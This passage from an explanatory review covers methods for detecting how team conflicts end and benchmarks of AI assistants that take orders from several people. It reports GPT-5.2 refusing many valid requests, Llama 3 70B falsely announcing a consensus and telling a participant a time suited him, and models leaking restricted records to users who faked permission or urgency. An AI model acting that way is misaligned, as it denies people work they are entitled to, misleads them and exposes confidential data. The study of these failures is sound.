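| Qwen3 | Actions | 0.276 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-5 | Actions | 0.382 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3.2 | Actions, speech and gesture | 0.118 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3 | Actions, speech and gesture | 0.139 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-5 | Actions, speech and gesture | 0.029 | 0.250 |
| Common-ground rules | Actions, speech and gesture | 0.062 | 0.369 |

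Every model did worse on individual turns but better on the final structure when speech and gesture were added. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra material helps a model that has the whole conversation but is mostly noise within a single turn. The scores could also have changed just because the two tests asked for different kinds of answer. Models that received only actions had to draw each director's view as a grid, while models that also received speech and gesture listed relations between blocks.

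Zhu and colleagues also asked the models to list the common ground, and compared their lists with the output of the rules. Mean overlap was small, between 0.12 and 0.29 turn by turn and between 0.14 and 0.36 over whole conversations. The models and the rules therefore disagree, but this comparison doesn't show which is closer to what the participants believed.

These scores measure how well software can reconstruct a team's work from annotations, so the low ones don't mean that the teams did badly. Given all the evidence, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 scored zero on Groups 4 and 5, yet Zhu and colleagues report no failure except Group 7's. On the average measure, the rules scored highest for Group 7, at 0.250, about twice their best score for any other group.

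In another odd result, Qwen3 and GPT-5-mini perfectly matched the rules' account of Group 7's common ground. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to confusion within the group, which left very little common ground to find. A model may be able to tell that a team hasn't agreed on much but still be poor at working out what a more successful team has agreed on. Two of the three models were small and chosen to save computing costs, so stronger models might do better at both.

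These tests treat the structure on the table as a record of what the group has accepted. That is reasonable at the end, when all three directors have approved it. Earlier, the builder may have placed a block just to try an idea, or Ben may not have noticed yet that it contradicts his picture. The structure would also look the same whether the group had agreed or the builder had silently made the choice.

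### What recordings of a few groups can establish

Because the recordings' annotations are timestamped, a researcher can trace how a conflict was settled by checking whether Ben objected before or after the builder placed the block, whether he pointed or explained what he could see, and whether the builder then removed the block. But Zhu and colleagues do not report how many conflicts arose, how long they lasted, or whether the groups settled them by explaining viewpoints, outvoting someone or giving in.

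The recordings also don't provide a reliable success rate. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the ten groups they annotated. Even if the sample was random, nine successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The participants were also young, 23 on average. The task was in English, but more than half of those who gave their native language weren't native English speakers, so some of their misunderstandings may have had nothing to do with partial information.

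To find out whether a way of talking helps a team settle a conflict, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. Healey and colleagues (2018), in *Running Repairs*, intercepted specific questions in text chats, such as "on the left?", and replaced them with "what?", which suggests a more serious misunderstanding. Participants quickly switched to more abstract descriptions. Researchers who saw the same sequence in an ordinary conversation could not tell whether the question had caused the switch.

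No published study appears to have given people and language models this task under the same conditions. The nearest is the CRAFT experiment by Nath and colleagues, in which models play all four roles. The builder learns from its prompt which wall each director sees, and is instructed to start with any block or position on which two or more directors agree. The human groups had to work out the viewpoints themselves and received no procedure for handling disagreement, but they could point at blocks and see each other nod. If the models completed fewer buildings than the human groups, these differences might be the reason.

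## Detecting agreement, correction and resolution in dialogue

To find out how teams settle conflicts, a researcher has to infer from the record when each conflict ended, because people rarely announce it. Nath and colleagues print an exchange of 23 utterances, lasting just under 30 seconds, from one of the human groups that Zhu and colleagues recorded. It is a good test for any method of detecting resolution.

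The builder starts by asking "This green?" A director says yes and wants it on top of the blue. The builder asks "Right here?" and gets four noes in a row. Then a director says, "The yellow that we have, for me it is showing green." The builder suggests it might be a darkish green, and a director replies that it's a normal green. When the builder asks "So this is green?", a director says yes, and 0.3 seconds later a director says "That's yellow for me." At the end, a director tells the builder "the bottom one is green". The builder then removes a small red block, although nobody has mentioned anything red.

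### Counting yes and no

The simplest detector uses cue words. A researcher lists words that signal agreement or correction, and a program searches each utterance for them and applies a rule to determine when the conflict is over.

If the program counts "yes" and "yeah" as agreement and "no" and "not" as correction, it finds five agreements and four corrections in this exchange. It has to match whole words, or it will count the "no" in "normal green" as a correction. Adding "right" to the agreement words could produce a false match, because the builder's "Right here?" is a question.

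The program misses three statements of mismatch: the remark about yellow showing green, the builder's "I cannot see any yellow over there", and "That's yellow for me." These are the best evidence that the participants are seeing or describing different things. Adding "for me" to the list would catch two of them, but also "that works for me".

The closing rule, which determines when a conflict counts as over, matters as much as the list. The table shows when that would happen under three possible rules. The builder removes the red block 29.6 seconds into the exchange.

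| Rule | Conflict ends at | Time before the action |
|---|---|---|
| First "yes" or "yeah" | 1.1 s | 28.5 s |
| First "yes" or "yeah" with no "no" or "not" in the next five seconds | 22.7 s | 6.9 s |
| Last "yes" or "yeah" before the action | 28.0 s | 1.6 s |

Treating the first "yes" as the resolution ends the conflict before anyone has mentioned yellow. Waiting five seconds for an objection works better, but the builder asks "Which one's this color?" only 3.4 seconds after the supposed end. Using the last "yeah" works only in hindsight, because a program running live can't predict whether another will follow.

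Even a perfect list of cue words wouldn't identify what the speaker agreed to. The "yeah" at 22.7 seconds is agreement that one block is yellow, and the one at 28.0 seconds is agreement that another is green. A program that only counts cue words would treat both as agreement to the same thing.

### Working out what each turn answers

A *dialogue act* is what a speaker does with an utterance, such as asking a question, agreeing or correcting someone. A program usually needs the earlier turn as well as the utterance itself to classify these acts, since "yes" means little without the question it answers.

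*Identifying agreement and disagreement in conversational speech* (Galley, McKeown and colleagues, 2004) describes a classifier that first finds the earlier turn each utterance responds to, using the words, their timing and the structure of the conversation. It then labels the utterance as agreement or disagreement, partly based on who has agreed or disagreed before. It was right 86.9% of the time, 4.9 percentage points better than previous work.

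That figure is more than twenty years old, and newer studies mostly measure something else, so it's hard to say how well a current classifier would do on meetings. Accuracy also depends on the mix of utterances. If nine in ten express neither agreement nor disagreement, a program that always answers "neither" is 90% accurate without detecting any agreement or disagreement. Wang, Precoda and colleagues faced this kind of imbalance in English and Arabic broadcast conversations, and tried different ways of sampling the training data to deal with it (*Identifying Agreement/Disagreement in Conversational Speech*, 2011). The mix also varies between settings. According to *Improving Agreement and Disagreement Identification in Online Discussions* (2016), people disagree much more online than in the material that earlier studies used. Work on group chat includes *Dialogue Act Classification in Group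 Chats with DAG-LSTMs* (2019).

Listeners also say "yeah" just to show that they are following. Linguists call these short responses *backchannels*, and they are easy to confuse with agreement. *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* reports that a classifier mistook explicit agreements for backchannels more often than for anything else. A program using only the sound of the speech, such as its length, loudness and pauses, told the two apart 68.8% of the time. Some backchannels do express agreement, but to different degrees. Annotators for the competition described in *MultiMediate '22* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) therefore rated how much agreement each backchannel in a group conversation expressed, and contestants had to estimate the rating.

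When several people are talking, the program also needs to know who is speaking. In *Detecting agreement in multi-party dialogue*, Addlesee, Denley and colleagues (2023) had a conversational agent host a quiz in which the players had to agree on answers. One version used software that identifies speakers by voice, and it detected agreement with an accuracy of 0.28. A simpler method, based on how often and how close together the players mentioned an answer, reached 0.44. Identifying speakers should help in principle, but misidentifying them can apparently make detection less accurate than not identifying them at all.

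The exchange about the green block has the same problem, because Nath and colleagues label all three directors "Director". One person may have said both "Yes" and "That's yellow for me", correcting a slip, or two directors may have contradicted each other. The 0.3-second gap makes two speakers plausible but doesn't prove there were two.

Linking turns can also change what the conflict seems to be about. After "That's yellow for me", the builder asks "This is yellow?" and hears "No", followed by "The long." The director may be saying that the builder has the wrong block rather than answering the question about its colour. A classifier would be right to label the "no" as a correction, but the builder would still need to know what it corrected.

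### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge can read the whole exchange, so it doesn't depend on a list of cue words. The researcher writes a question, gives the judge the messages and any background it needs, and turns the judge's answers into scores. Before relying on the scores, the researcher should compare a sample of them with people's answers to the same question.

In *Finding Common Ground*, Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to decide when the participants in a simulated expert meeting agreed, so that the debate could end. They first tested six models on a related skill, judging whether a text is for or against something. The models were right 43% to 67% of the time on short online posts with little context, and 73% to 93% on single claims with a clearly stated topic. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

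Two people can take the same side on a topic and still disagree with each other, though. Ana and Ben both want a red block in the corner but disagree about its size. Heller and colleagues had no correct answers for the meeting itself, so they used another language model to grade the decisions. High grades would show that the two models produce similar readings of the debate, but not that the participants agreed.

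Nath and colleagues used an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, to grade the directors' messages in CRAFT. One of the grading questions, MM7, is whether a message will "acknowledge or attempt to resolve the conflict" if another director gave a conflicting instruction in the same turn. A "yes" scores 1, "unclear" 0.5 and "no" 0.

MM7 measures attempts to resolve a conflict. If Ana says "I know Ben wants a large block there, but I need a small one", her message should get a "yes", even though she and Ben still disagree about the corner. She should get a "no" if she silently drops her request, even though that ends the conflict.

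The question also has no good answer when there's no conflict. A strict judge might say "no" because the message acknowledges nothing, while a lenient one might say "yes" because there was nothing to acknowledge. An average over all turns therefore depends partly on how often the directors clashed and how the judge handled turns without a conflict. Nath and colleagues allowed "not applicable" for a question about why a move had failed, and the same option would have helped here.

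Turn-taking makes this worse. One to three directors speak in each turn, one after another. The average is two, so about half of all messages come from the first speaker in a turn. If Ana speaks first and Ben then contradicts her, a judge who sees both messages could mark her down for ignoring a conflict that didn't exist when she spoke.

### How judges can agree on 81% of cases and still be unreliable

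To check the judge, Nath and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o, answer the same questions about a sample of 600 director messages. On MM7 the two models gave the same answer in 81.0% of cases, but their weighted kappa was only 0.252. Kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement depends on how often each judge gives each answer, and it is high if both nearly always give the same one. Suppose each judge answers "yes" for 90 of the 600 messages and "no" for the other 510. These counts are invented, but they come close to the published result.

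| | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: yes | 33 | 57 | 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini: no | 57 | 453 | 510 |
| Total | 90 | 510 | 600 |

The judges agree on 33 + 453 = 486 messages, which is 81%. If each had given the same number of "yes" and "no" answers at random, both would have said "yes" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and "no" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, for a total agreement of 74.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.25.

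In this example, the two judges agree mostly on messages they both marked "no". Of the 90 messages that GPT-4o-mini marked "yes", GPT-4o also marked only 33 "yes". A researcher looking for messages in which directors acknowledged a conflict would get very different lists from the two judges. If "yes" were the common answer, the judges would disagree about which messages had ignored a conflict.

The real calculation is slightly different because MM7 has a third answer, "unclear". Weighted kappa counts "yes" against "no" as a full disagreement, and "unclear" against either as half of one. The published figures imply that chance agreement is high in either case, at about 0.75 if every disagreement was between "yes" and "no", and about 0.87 if every one involved "unclear".

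Nath and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models, and the judges did better at this. The two judges' rankings of the 15 director models by average MM7 score had a correlation of 0.682. Averaging can improve the results because random errors on single messages tend to cancel out. But the two judges come from the same company and may share biases that don't cancel out.

Another of their questions, which asks whether the builder's written confirmation indicates that it understood what the directors collectively wanted, shows the opposite pattern. The judges agreed fairly well on individual turns (kappa 0.553), but their rankings of the models barely correlated (0.052). A judge that is good enough for scoring turns may therefore be useless for ranking models, and vice versa. GPT-4o-mini also played the builder in every game, so on this question it was grading its own confirmations.

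No human checked any of these grades. Nath and colleagues say that human evaluation wasn't feasible with thousands of long game logs. That may be true of the full set, but people could have graded some of the 600 messages that GPT-4o checked. Without human grades, even perfect agreement between the models wouldn't show that their grades were correct.

Models with higher MM7 scores didn't make more progress on the building. Across the 15 models, the correlation was −0.284 (p = 0.304). With so few models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.27, so acknowledging conflicts could be useless, harmful or slightly helpful. The MM7 score is also noisy and counts attempts in turns with no conflict, which might hide a real benefit.

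### Disagreements that nobody mentions

Some conflicts leave no trace in the conversation, so cue words, classifiers and judges can't detect them. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, give the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it. The engineer agrees, and a detector would register a clear instruction and agreement. But the engineer then spends a week studying PyTorch, a modern programming library, when the lead meant an older one called Lua-Torch.

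They solve this by asking the participants. A language model reads the transcript and the speakers' public roles, then writes multiple-choice questions about points on which the speakers might disagree. Each participant answers alone. If two of them choose different answers, the participants decide whether the question exposed a real disagreement they hadn't discussed.

For a controlled test, Liu and colleagues had a language model write two-person dialogues around planted disagreements and told it not to let the speakers debate them openly. Another model then answered questions as the participants. Detectors were scored by F1, which falls when they raise false alarms or miss real disagreements. When nine models were asked to list the hidden disagreements, the best scored 33.8%. With multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 scored 49.5%. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task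 scored 51.8%, which isn't a statistically significant improvement on GPT-5.4.

Most of the difficulty comes from missing information. When the models could read the participants' private goals and assumptions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 82.0%, and the score of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 28.0% to 75.8%. A model that is better at reading transcripts may therefore still miss many disagreements, because the evidence is in goals and assumptions that participants haven't stated.

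In 18 real meetings with 43 participants, the trained model found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed. When participants' answers to a question differed, they confirmed a real disagreement 94.5% of the time. These are the most convincing results in the study, since real people both answered the questions and judged whether they disagreed. But some of the questions might have created disagreements by making people choose an answer on a matter they hadn't thought about. Nobody knows how many disagreements the model missed in total, but it found 52.9% of the 87 that the three models in this part of the study found between them.

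The questions can improve a team's results as well as measure its disagreement. Liu and colleagues tried them with teams of Qwen3-8B agents on HiddenBench, a set of group tasks. The teams solved 24.6% of the tasks after an ordinary discussion, 26.2% when the agents also had to reconsider whether they still disagreed, and 35.4% with questions from the trained model. Questions from Qwen3-8B itself triggered extra discussion as often as the trained model's but raised the score only to 27.7%, so the content of the questions seems to matter more than the extra discussion.

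### What the builder writes down

In CRAFT, the builder attaches a short written confirmation to each move. It is instructed to name any director it followed and to say whether the directors agreed or conflicted. This confirmation may be the most direct record of how the builder settled a conflict.

Nath and colleagues used the confirmations to estimate how much influence each director had. Their program uses only turns in which the builder made a correct move, and it discards messages that are empty, cut off, nearly identical to another director's, or made up entirely of raw data about the board. It then searches the confirmation for each director's name and adjusts the counts for how often that director spoke. The three shares, which add up to one, averaged 0.332 for the director who sees the left wall, 0.352 for the far wall and 0.316 for the right wall.

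The builder therefore credited the directors about equally. Nath and colleagues point out that this measures observed influence, and that the builder might have made the same move without the director it named.

This method has several drawbacks for detecting how conflicts end. It leaves out incorrect moves, so it misses every conflict that the builder settled wrongly. It also throws out nearly identical messages, which are often the clearest cases of agreement. And it counts only names, without using the remark about agreement or conflict.

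A director's name in a confirmation can also mislead about whom the builder obeyed. The sample confirmations in the builder's instructions include "Placing small orange block at bottom-left of D1's side as requested". Here "D1" is part of the block's position, and only "as requested" suggests whom the builder obeyed. On a corner that two directors can see, the builder could follow one director and describe the position from the other's side. Nath and colleagues don't explain whether their program can distinguish these uses of a name.

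The builder writes the confirmation before the game accepts or rejects the move. It can say that it has followed Ana and placed a block, only for the game to reject the move because the block doesn't fit. Anyone using these confirmations needs to compare them with what happened on the board.

### Checking the blocks

A researcher can detect resolution from the state of the task, without interpreting anyone's words. The researcher first identifies the contested action, such as placing a small or a large block in the corner, and looks for the builder's next move there. A program then compares that move with the target and checks whether the builder later undoes it. In CRAFT, the program compares each move with a list of moves that would bring the building closer to the target.

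Checking the move is more objective than interpreting what people say, but the builder may get the block right by luck or without noticing that the directors disagreed. Nath and colleagues also warn that a move can be correct now and cause problems later. Without a shared target, the program can only check the move against an arbitration rule.

The researcher must also link the dialogue to the right action. In the human recordings, Zhu and colleagues had a program search for builder actions close in time to each utterance or gesture. When a speaker mentioned a block by colour and shape, the program used later actions to identify it. This method is reasonable for annotating a finished recording, but a program can't use it live. It could also hide a misunderstanding. If Ana asks for one red block and the builder picks up another, the later action is poor evidence of what she meant.

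The 23-utterance exchange is hard to interpret because the participants were arguing about yellow and green blocks, but the next action removed a red one. The builder may have been making room for the green block, or may have misunderstood. Nath and colleagues treat the whole conversation as the lead-up to this move, although no one mentions it. To tell why the builder removed the red block, a researcher would need the target, the board before the move and the builder's next few actions.

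### Treating utterances as evidence

The methods so far look for a particular sign that a conflict has ended. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, built an agent that instead uses everything its partner says and does to update a set of probabilities. The agent works with its partner in a simulated kitchen, where new orders keep arriving, and has to infer who is doing which job. For each possible division of the work, $h$, it calculates

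$$P(h \mid \text{history}) \propto P(h) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, h)\, P(z_t \mid h)$$

Here $P(h)$ is the agent's initial belief, $a_t$ is what the agents do in state $s_t$, and $z_t$ is what they say. A language model supplies $P(z_t \mid h)$, the probability that someone would say those words if $h$ were true. Silence leaves the probabilities unchanged. The agent speaks when it is too uncertain, measured by entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. In the experiments, it spoke when the entropy was at least 70% of its maximum.

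The agent can also learn about the part of the kitchen it can't see from what its partner says. If the partner says it will make a dish alone, the agent infers that the necessary ingredients are on the partner's side.

The same idea could help with the blocks. Suppose the builder thinks a disputed block is equally likely to be green or yellow. A director answers "yes" to "So this is green?", and the builder considers this answer nine times as likely if the block is green. The probability of green rises to 90%, and the entropy falls to 47% of its maximum, so the builder stays quiet. Then someone says "That's yellow for me", a remark the cue-word detector missed. If the builder considers this remark nine times as likely if the block is yellow, the probability of green returns to 50% and the builder asks again.

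For this to work, the formula would need to take the preceding question into account. Groholski and colleagues calculate the probability of an utterance from the possible division of work alone, which suits their agents because they announce who is doing what. But "yes" is about equally likely whether the block is green or yellow, so it is evidence only when combined with the builder's question. The builder would also need to discount repetition. The formula multiplies the evidence from each utterance as if it were independent, so one director saying "yellow" three times would count as much as three directors each saying it once.

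A more basic limit is that the calculation assumes one of the possibilities is true. This is so when people disagree about a fact, but not when they want different things. If Ana wants a tower and Ben wants a wall, a probability of 50% for each would describe the builder's position badly, since no further evidence will reveal which one "the team" wants. The builder can also be confident of something that isn't common ground. It may be certain that the block is green while a director still thinks it's yellow.

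In the partly hidden kitchen, agents that could talk finished 18 time steps sooner on average than agents that couldn't. This shows that talking helps when agents can't see each other's work, although Groholski and colleagues ran each setup only six times. They acknowledge that their agents can't ask questions, negotiate or repair misunderstandings, so the experiment doesn't test whether this method can detect the end of a disagreement.

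### Scoring noticing, saying, settling and correctness

Since each method picks up something different, a sensible procedure would combine them and keep the scores separate. It could work like this:

1. Find the conflicts. Convert each instruction into the actions it calls for, and check whether the builder could carry them all out. This doesn't depend on anyone mentioning the conflict, and turns without one drop out, which avoids the main problem with MM7. Record the kind of conflict and who has a stake in it.
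2. Score noticing. If the builder is a language model, look for the conflict in its private reasoning, then ask a copy of it a neutral question, such as what each director wants in the corner. An unprompted mention is strong evidence. An answer that lists both orders shows only that the model had the information. With people, private questions at the end of the session are safer than interruptions, which might alert them.
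3. Score saying. Check whether anyone tells the others that the instructions clash, or that they see different things. An LLM judge could do this if people have verified a sample of its answers.
4. Score settling. Look for an action or decision on the contested point, after which nobody with a stake objects, repeats a rival order or undoes the action for a fixed time. Record whether everyone with a stake accepted it openly or some just stayed silent.
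5. Score correctness. Compare the result with the target if there is one, and otherwise with the arbitration rule. If there is neither, enter "not applicable".

Applied to the exchange about the green block, the procedure gives a less tidy answer than a cue-word rule.

| Score | Result | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Yes, for at least one director, about four seconds in | Private answers from the others |
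| Saying | Yes, a director says that the colour looks different | The name of each speaker and the turn each remark answers |
| Settling | Unclear, because the builder's next move involves a red block | The board before and after, gestures and later moves |
| Correctness | Unknown | The target and the position of each block |

To test such a detector, researchers would need recordings in which people have labelled each conflict from beginning to end. The labels should include who spoke, which earlier turn each utterance answers, which block it refers to and whether the speaker was accepting, rejecting or merely listening. The recordings of Zhu and colleagues already have many of the things needed, including blocks, claims and gestures, but they would still need labels for where each conflict starts and stops, and more reliable gesture detection.

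At least two people should label each conflict independently, without seeing a language model's answer first. Researchers should report the labellers' agreement separately for conflicts that ended and those that didn't, because a single percentage can hide poor agreement on the rarer kind. They should also test the detector on teams that weren't in its training data, because people on the same team tend to reuse expressions.

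If a detector is right 80% of the time, a researcher needs about 250 independent conflicts to measure its accuracy to within five percentage points. Conflicts within one team resemble each other, so the number needed in practice would be higher. The ten groups that Zhu and colleagues have annotated are unlikely to be enough.

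## Tests of one agent that takes orders from several people

Muses-Bench, the benchmark Yang and colleagues built around their weighted formula, tests 26 language models as workplace assistants that have to sort out conflicting orders, guard confidential records or schedule a meeting. Because the researchers wrote the conflicts themselves, they know where each one is and which instruction should win, so they can score a model without interpreting a conversation.

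### Obeying the person with the most authority

In the first scenario, between two and ten colleagues send requests to the assistant. A chief executive might ask it to halt development of a new product and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue development and post updates to a personal blog. Each colleague has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for an executive. The assistant must list which requests it accepts and which it refuses, favoring the colleague with higher authority when requests conflict and keeping to the company's overall objective.

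The score for this list is F1, which is twice the number of valid requests that the assistant accepts, divided by the number of requests it accepts plus the number of valid requests. The Dice coefficient has the same formula.

If three requests are valid and the assistant accepts four, including all three valid ones, its score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 0.857. If it accepts only two of the valid requests and nothing else, it scores 0.8. A middling score is weak evidence that an assistant can choose between people, because one that received five requests, three of them valid, would score 0.75 by accepting them all.

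A separate set of cases tests whether the assistant carries out the requests that should still apply. These requests contain requirements that a program can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words. Execution accuracy is the share of these requirements that the answer meets. The table gives both scores for eight of the models, along with their results in the other two scenarios. All scores are out of 100.

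| Model | Selection F1 | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 68.2 | 88.4 | 99.6 | 60.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.8 | 57.9 | 91.3 | 78.4 | 42.1 |
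| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Models that choose the right requests don't always carry them out well. Qwen3-4B usually chooses correctly but executes badly, while Grok-3 Mini does the opposite. GPT-5.2 has a low selection score largely because it turns down too many requests. It accepted fewer than half of those it should have, and got the whole list right in only 11% of cases. Newer models aren't reliably better at selection. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.9.

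Nearly every model carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 on compatible requests to 86.8 on conflicting ones, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2 to 91.2. The score of Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, fell from 86 to 62. Yang and colleagues conclude that conflict between users makes models substantially worse at carrying out requests.

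### Does the conflict cause the errors?

The paper's control experiments make that conclusion less certain. Four models received the same requests from one user at a time. The conflicting cases kept only the users with the highest authority, so the assistant had nobody to overrule.

| Model | Compatible, all users | Compatible, one user | Conflicting, all users | Conflicting, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
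| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

If conflicting orders caused the errors, having the model serve one user at a time should fix them. This worked for Qwen3-30B, and it removed most of the gap between compatible and conflicting cases for GPT-4o mini. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on the conflicting cases when it served a single user, and GPT-5.2 barely changed. With one user at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 21 points lower on requests from the conflicting cases than on requests from the compatible ones, and GPT-5.2 scored 9 points lower. The most likely explanation is that the winning requests in the conflicting cases are harder to carry out.

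This comparison is rough, because the compatible cases come from 187 scenarios and the conflicting ones from 368, and the two sets differ in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 also weren't among the four models with controls, so it's unknown how much of their drop comes from the conflict.

Yang and colleagues also tried two remedies on the conflicting cases. One added policy text to the prompt that stated who each user was, what authority they had, and how to resolve conflicts. It raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. The changes for GPT-5.2 (up 3.4) and GPT-4o mini (down 4.0) could be due to chance.

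The other remedy was a filter that removed every request from lower-ranking users before it reached the model. Yang and colleagues call it an oracle because it always keeps the right users' requests, which a real filter wouldn't. With the filter, GPT-4o mini gained 15.3 points and Qwen3-30B lost 5.2, though this loss could also be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove context the model needs. But Qwen3-30B gained 11 points when it served the top-ranking users one at a time, which also removed that context. So it may have trouble handling several people's requests at once, whatever their rank.

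Yang and colleagues also tested whether models follow the stated authority or defer to senior job titles. They gave the highest authority to the most junior title, usually an intern or a junior employee, and explained in the prompt that authority belonged to whoever owned the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, so it seems to rely partly on seniority when choosing whose instructions to follow.

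### Guarding a secret and agreeing on a time

In the second scenario, the assistant looks after a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and should give full access to the people on a list and none to anyone else. Some people who aren't on the list try to get access by claiming permission, inventing a role for themselves or insisting that the matter is urgent. The privacy score falls with each unauthorised person who gets access, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for.

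GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked private information, but it also failed about 40% of the people it should have helped. An agent can get a perfect privacy score by refusing everyone, so the two scores have to be read together. Privacy also declines as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

GPT-5.2 served 60.3% of authorised users when everyone shared the assistant, and 99.5% in the controls, where it dealt with each user alone. It leaked secrets in 32% of the control conversations with an unauthorised user, but never when everyone shared the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked more when others were present. Testing only one user at a time would therefore have overstated how much GPT-5.2 leaks when several users share it, and understated how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 does.

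The third scenario is meeting scheduling. In half of the 216 cases the participants state their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask. GLM-5.3 had the best success rate, 80.1%. It succeeded in 85.2% of the cases where participants volunteered their availability and 75.0% of those where they didn't. Success also declined as groups grew from two people towards twenty.

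In one case, a participant called Rupert said that he could do Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00 because of system maintenance. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, announced a consensus on 10:30, told Rupert that it had found a time that worked for him, and booked the meeting. Someone who looked for agreement only in the assistant's messages would have wrongly concluded that the conflict was resolved.

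For comparison, Yang and colleagues replaced the participants with one organiser who had everybody's calendar. The constraints stayed the same, but success rose by 15 to 32 points for each of the four models they tested. This suggests that having several principals makes a task harder, and it is better evidence than the drop in execution accuracy because the problem is identical. However, using one organiser also removed some of the conversation. The participants were played by a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them. Some failures may therefore occur because the simulated participants negotiate badly.

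### When the number of ranks grows

Software agents often work with more than two levels of instructions. A coding agent, for example, may get instructions from a system prompt, a configuration file, a tool manual and the user. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow an order of priority with up to 12 ranks. Its benchmark, *ManyIH-Bench*, has 853 tasks. Half are programming problems, and half are drawn from the prompts of 46 real agents.

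Each instruction has a numbered rank, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the lowest number. In a programming task, the instruction with rank 5 might ask for indents of two spaces, the one with rank 2 might ask for four spaces, and the one with rank 9 might ask for tabs. The model should then use four spaces. A typical programming task has 12 style instructions, of which the model should follow six. Zhang and colleagues assigned the ranks at random, so a model can't succeed by guessing which instruction sounds most important.

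Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 39.4%. Qwen3.5-397B scored 34.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%. The paper by Zhang and colleagues covered ten models when it was released in spring 2026 and covers thirteen in its current version, with the same top score. No later scores appear to be public, and newer models may well do better.

These figures look much worse than results with two ranks. In *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), GPT-5.4 on low reasoning effort put the system message above the user's in 98% to 100% of cases. But *ManyIH-Bench* counts a task as passed only if the model follows every winning instruction and, in the programming half, also writes code that works, so small error rates add up quickly.

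GPT-5.4 followed all the winning style instructions in 67.9% of programming tasks. Each task had six winning instructions, so if errors are independent, it followed each one about 94% of the time. Its published scores imply that it passed about 18% of the other half of the tasks, which require satisfying nearly 13 instructions on average. By the same calculation, it followed each of those about 87% of the time. Many of them conflict with no other instruction, so some of the failures have nothing to do with rank. More ranks do seem to make the problem harder, but not by as much as a fall from 99% to 39% suggests.

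To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the programming tasks with the same number of winning instructions.

| Ranks | Conflicts per task |
|---|---|
| 6 | None |
| 8 | 4 |
| 12 | Up to 11 |

Six models were tested on all three versions, and accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 steps up in difficulty. The total loss between the easiest and hardest versions ranged from 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which started with low accuracy, to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of winning instructions never changes, so the drop must come from the instructions that should lose. It is less clear whether the number of *ranks* causes the drop, because conflicts and total instructions rise at the same time. Adding more losing instructions at a single low rank would be a useful comparison.

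Longer reasoning helps some models a great deal. GPT-5.4 solved 15.5% of the programming tasks with reasoning off and 60.9% at high effort. The two Claude models did worse at low effort than with reasoning off, apparently because turning it off led them to work through the conflicts in their visible answers.

Results also depend more than they should on how the ranks are written in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues replaced rank numbers with scores, where the higher score wins, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the programming tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. They then changed the scores by at most three without changing their order, which leaves every correct answer the same. For five of six models, the result flipped between pass and fail in at least 8% of tasks. Some of these flips may be ordinary variation between runs, but a model that treats scores of 82 and 61 differently from 80 and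 63 is not simply applying the rule.

### What decides when nobody states a rank

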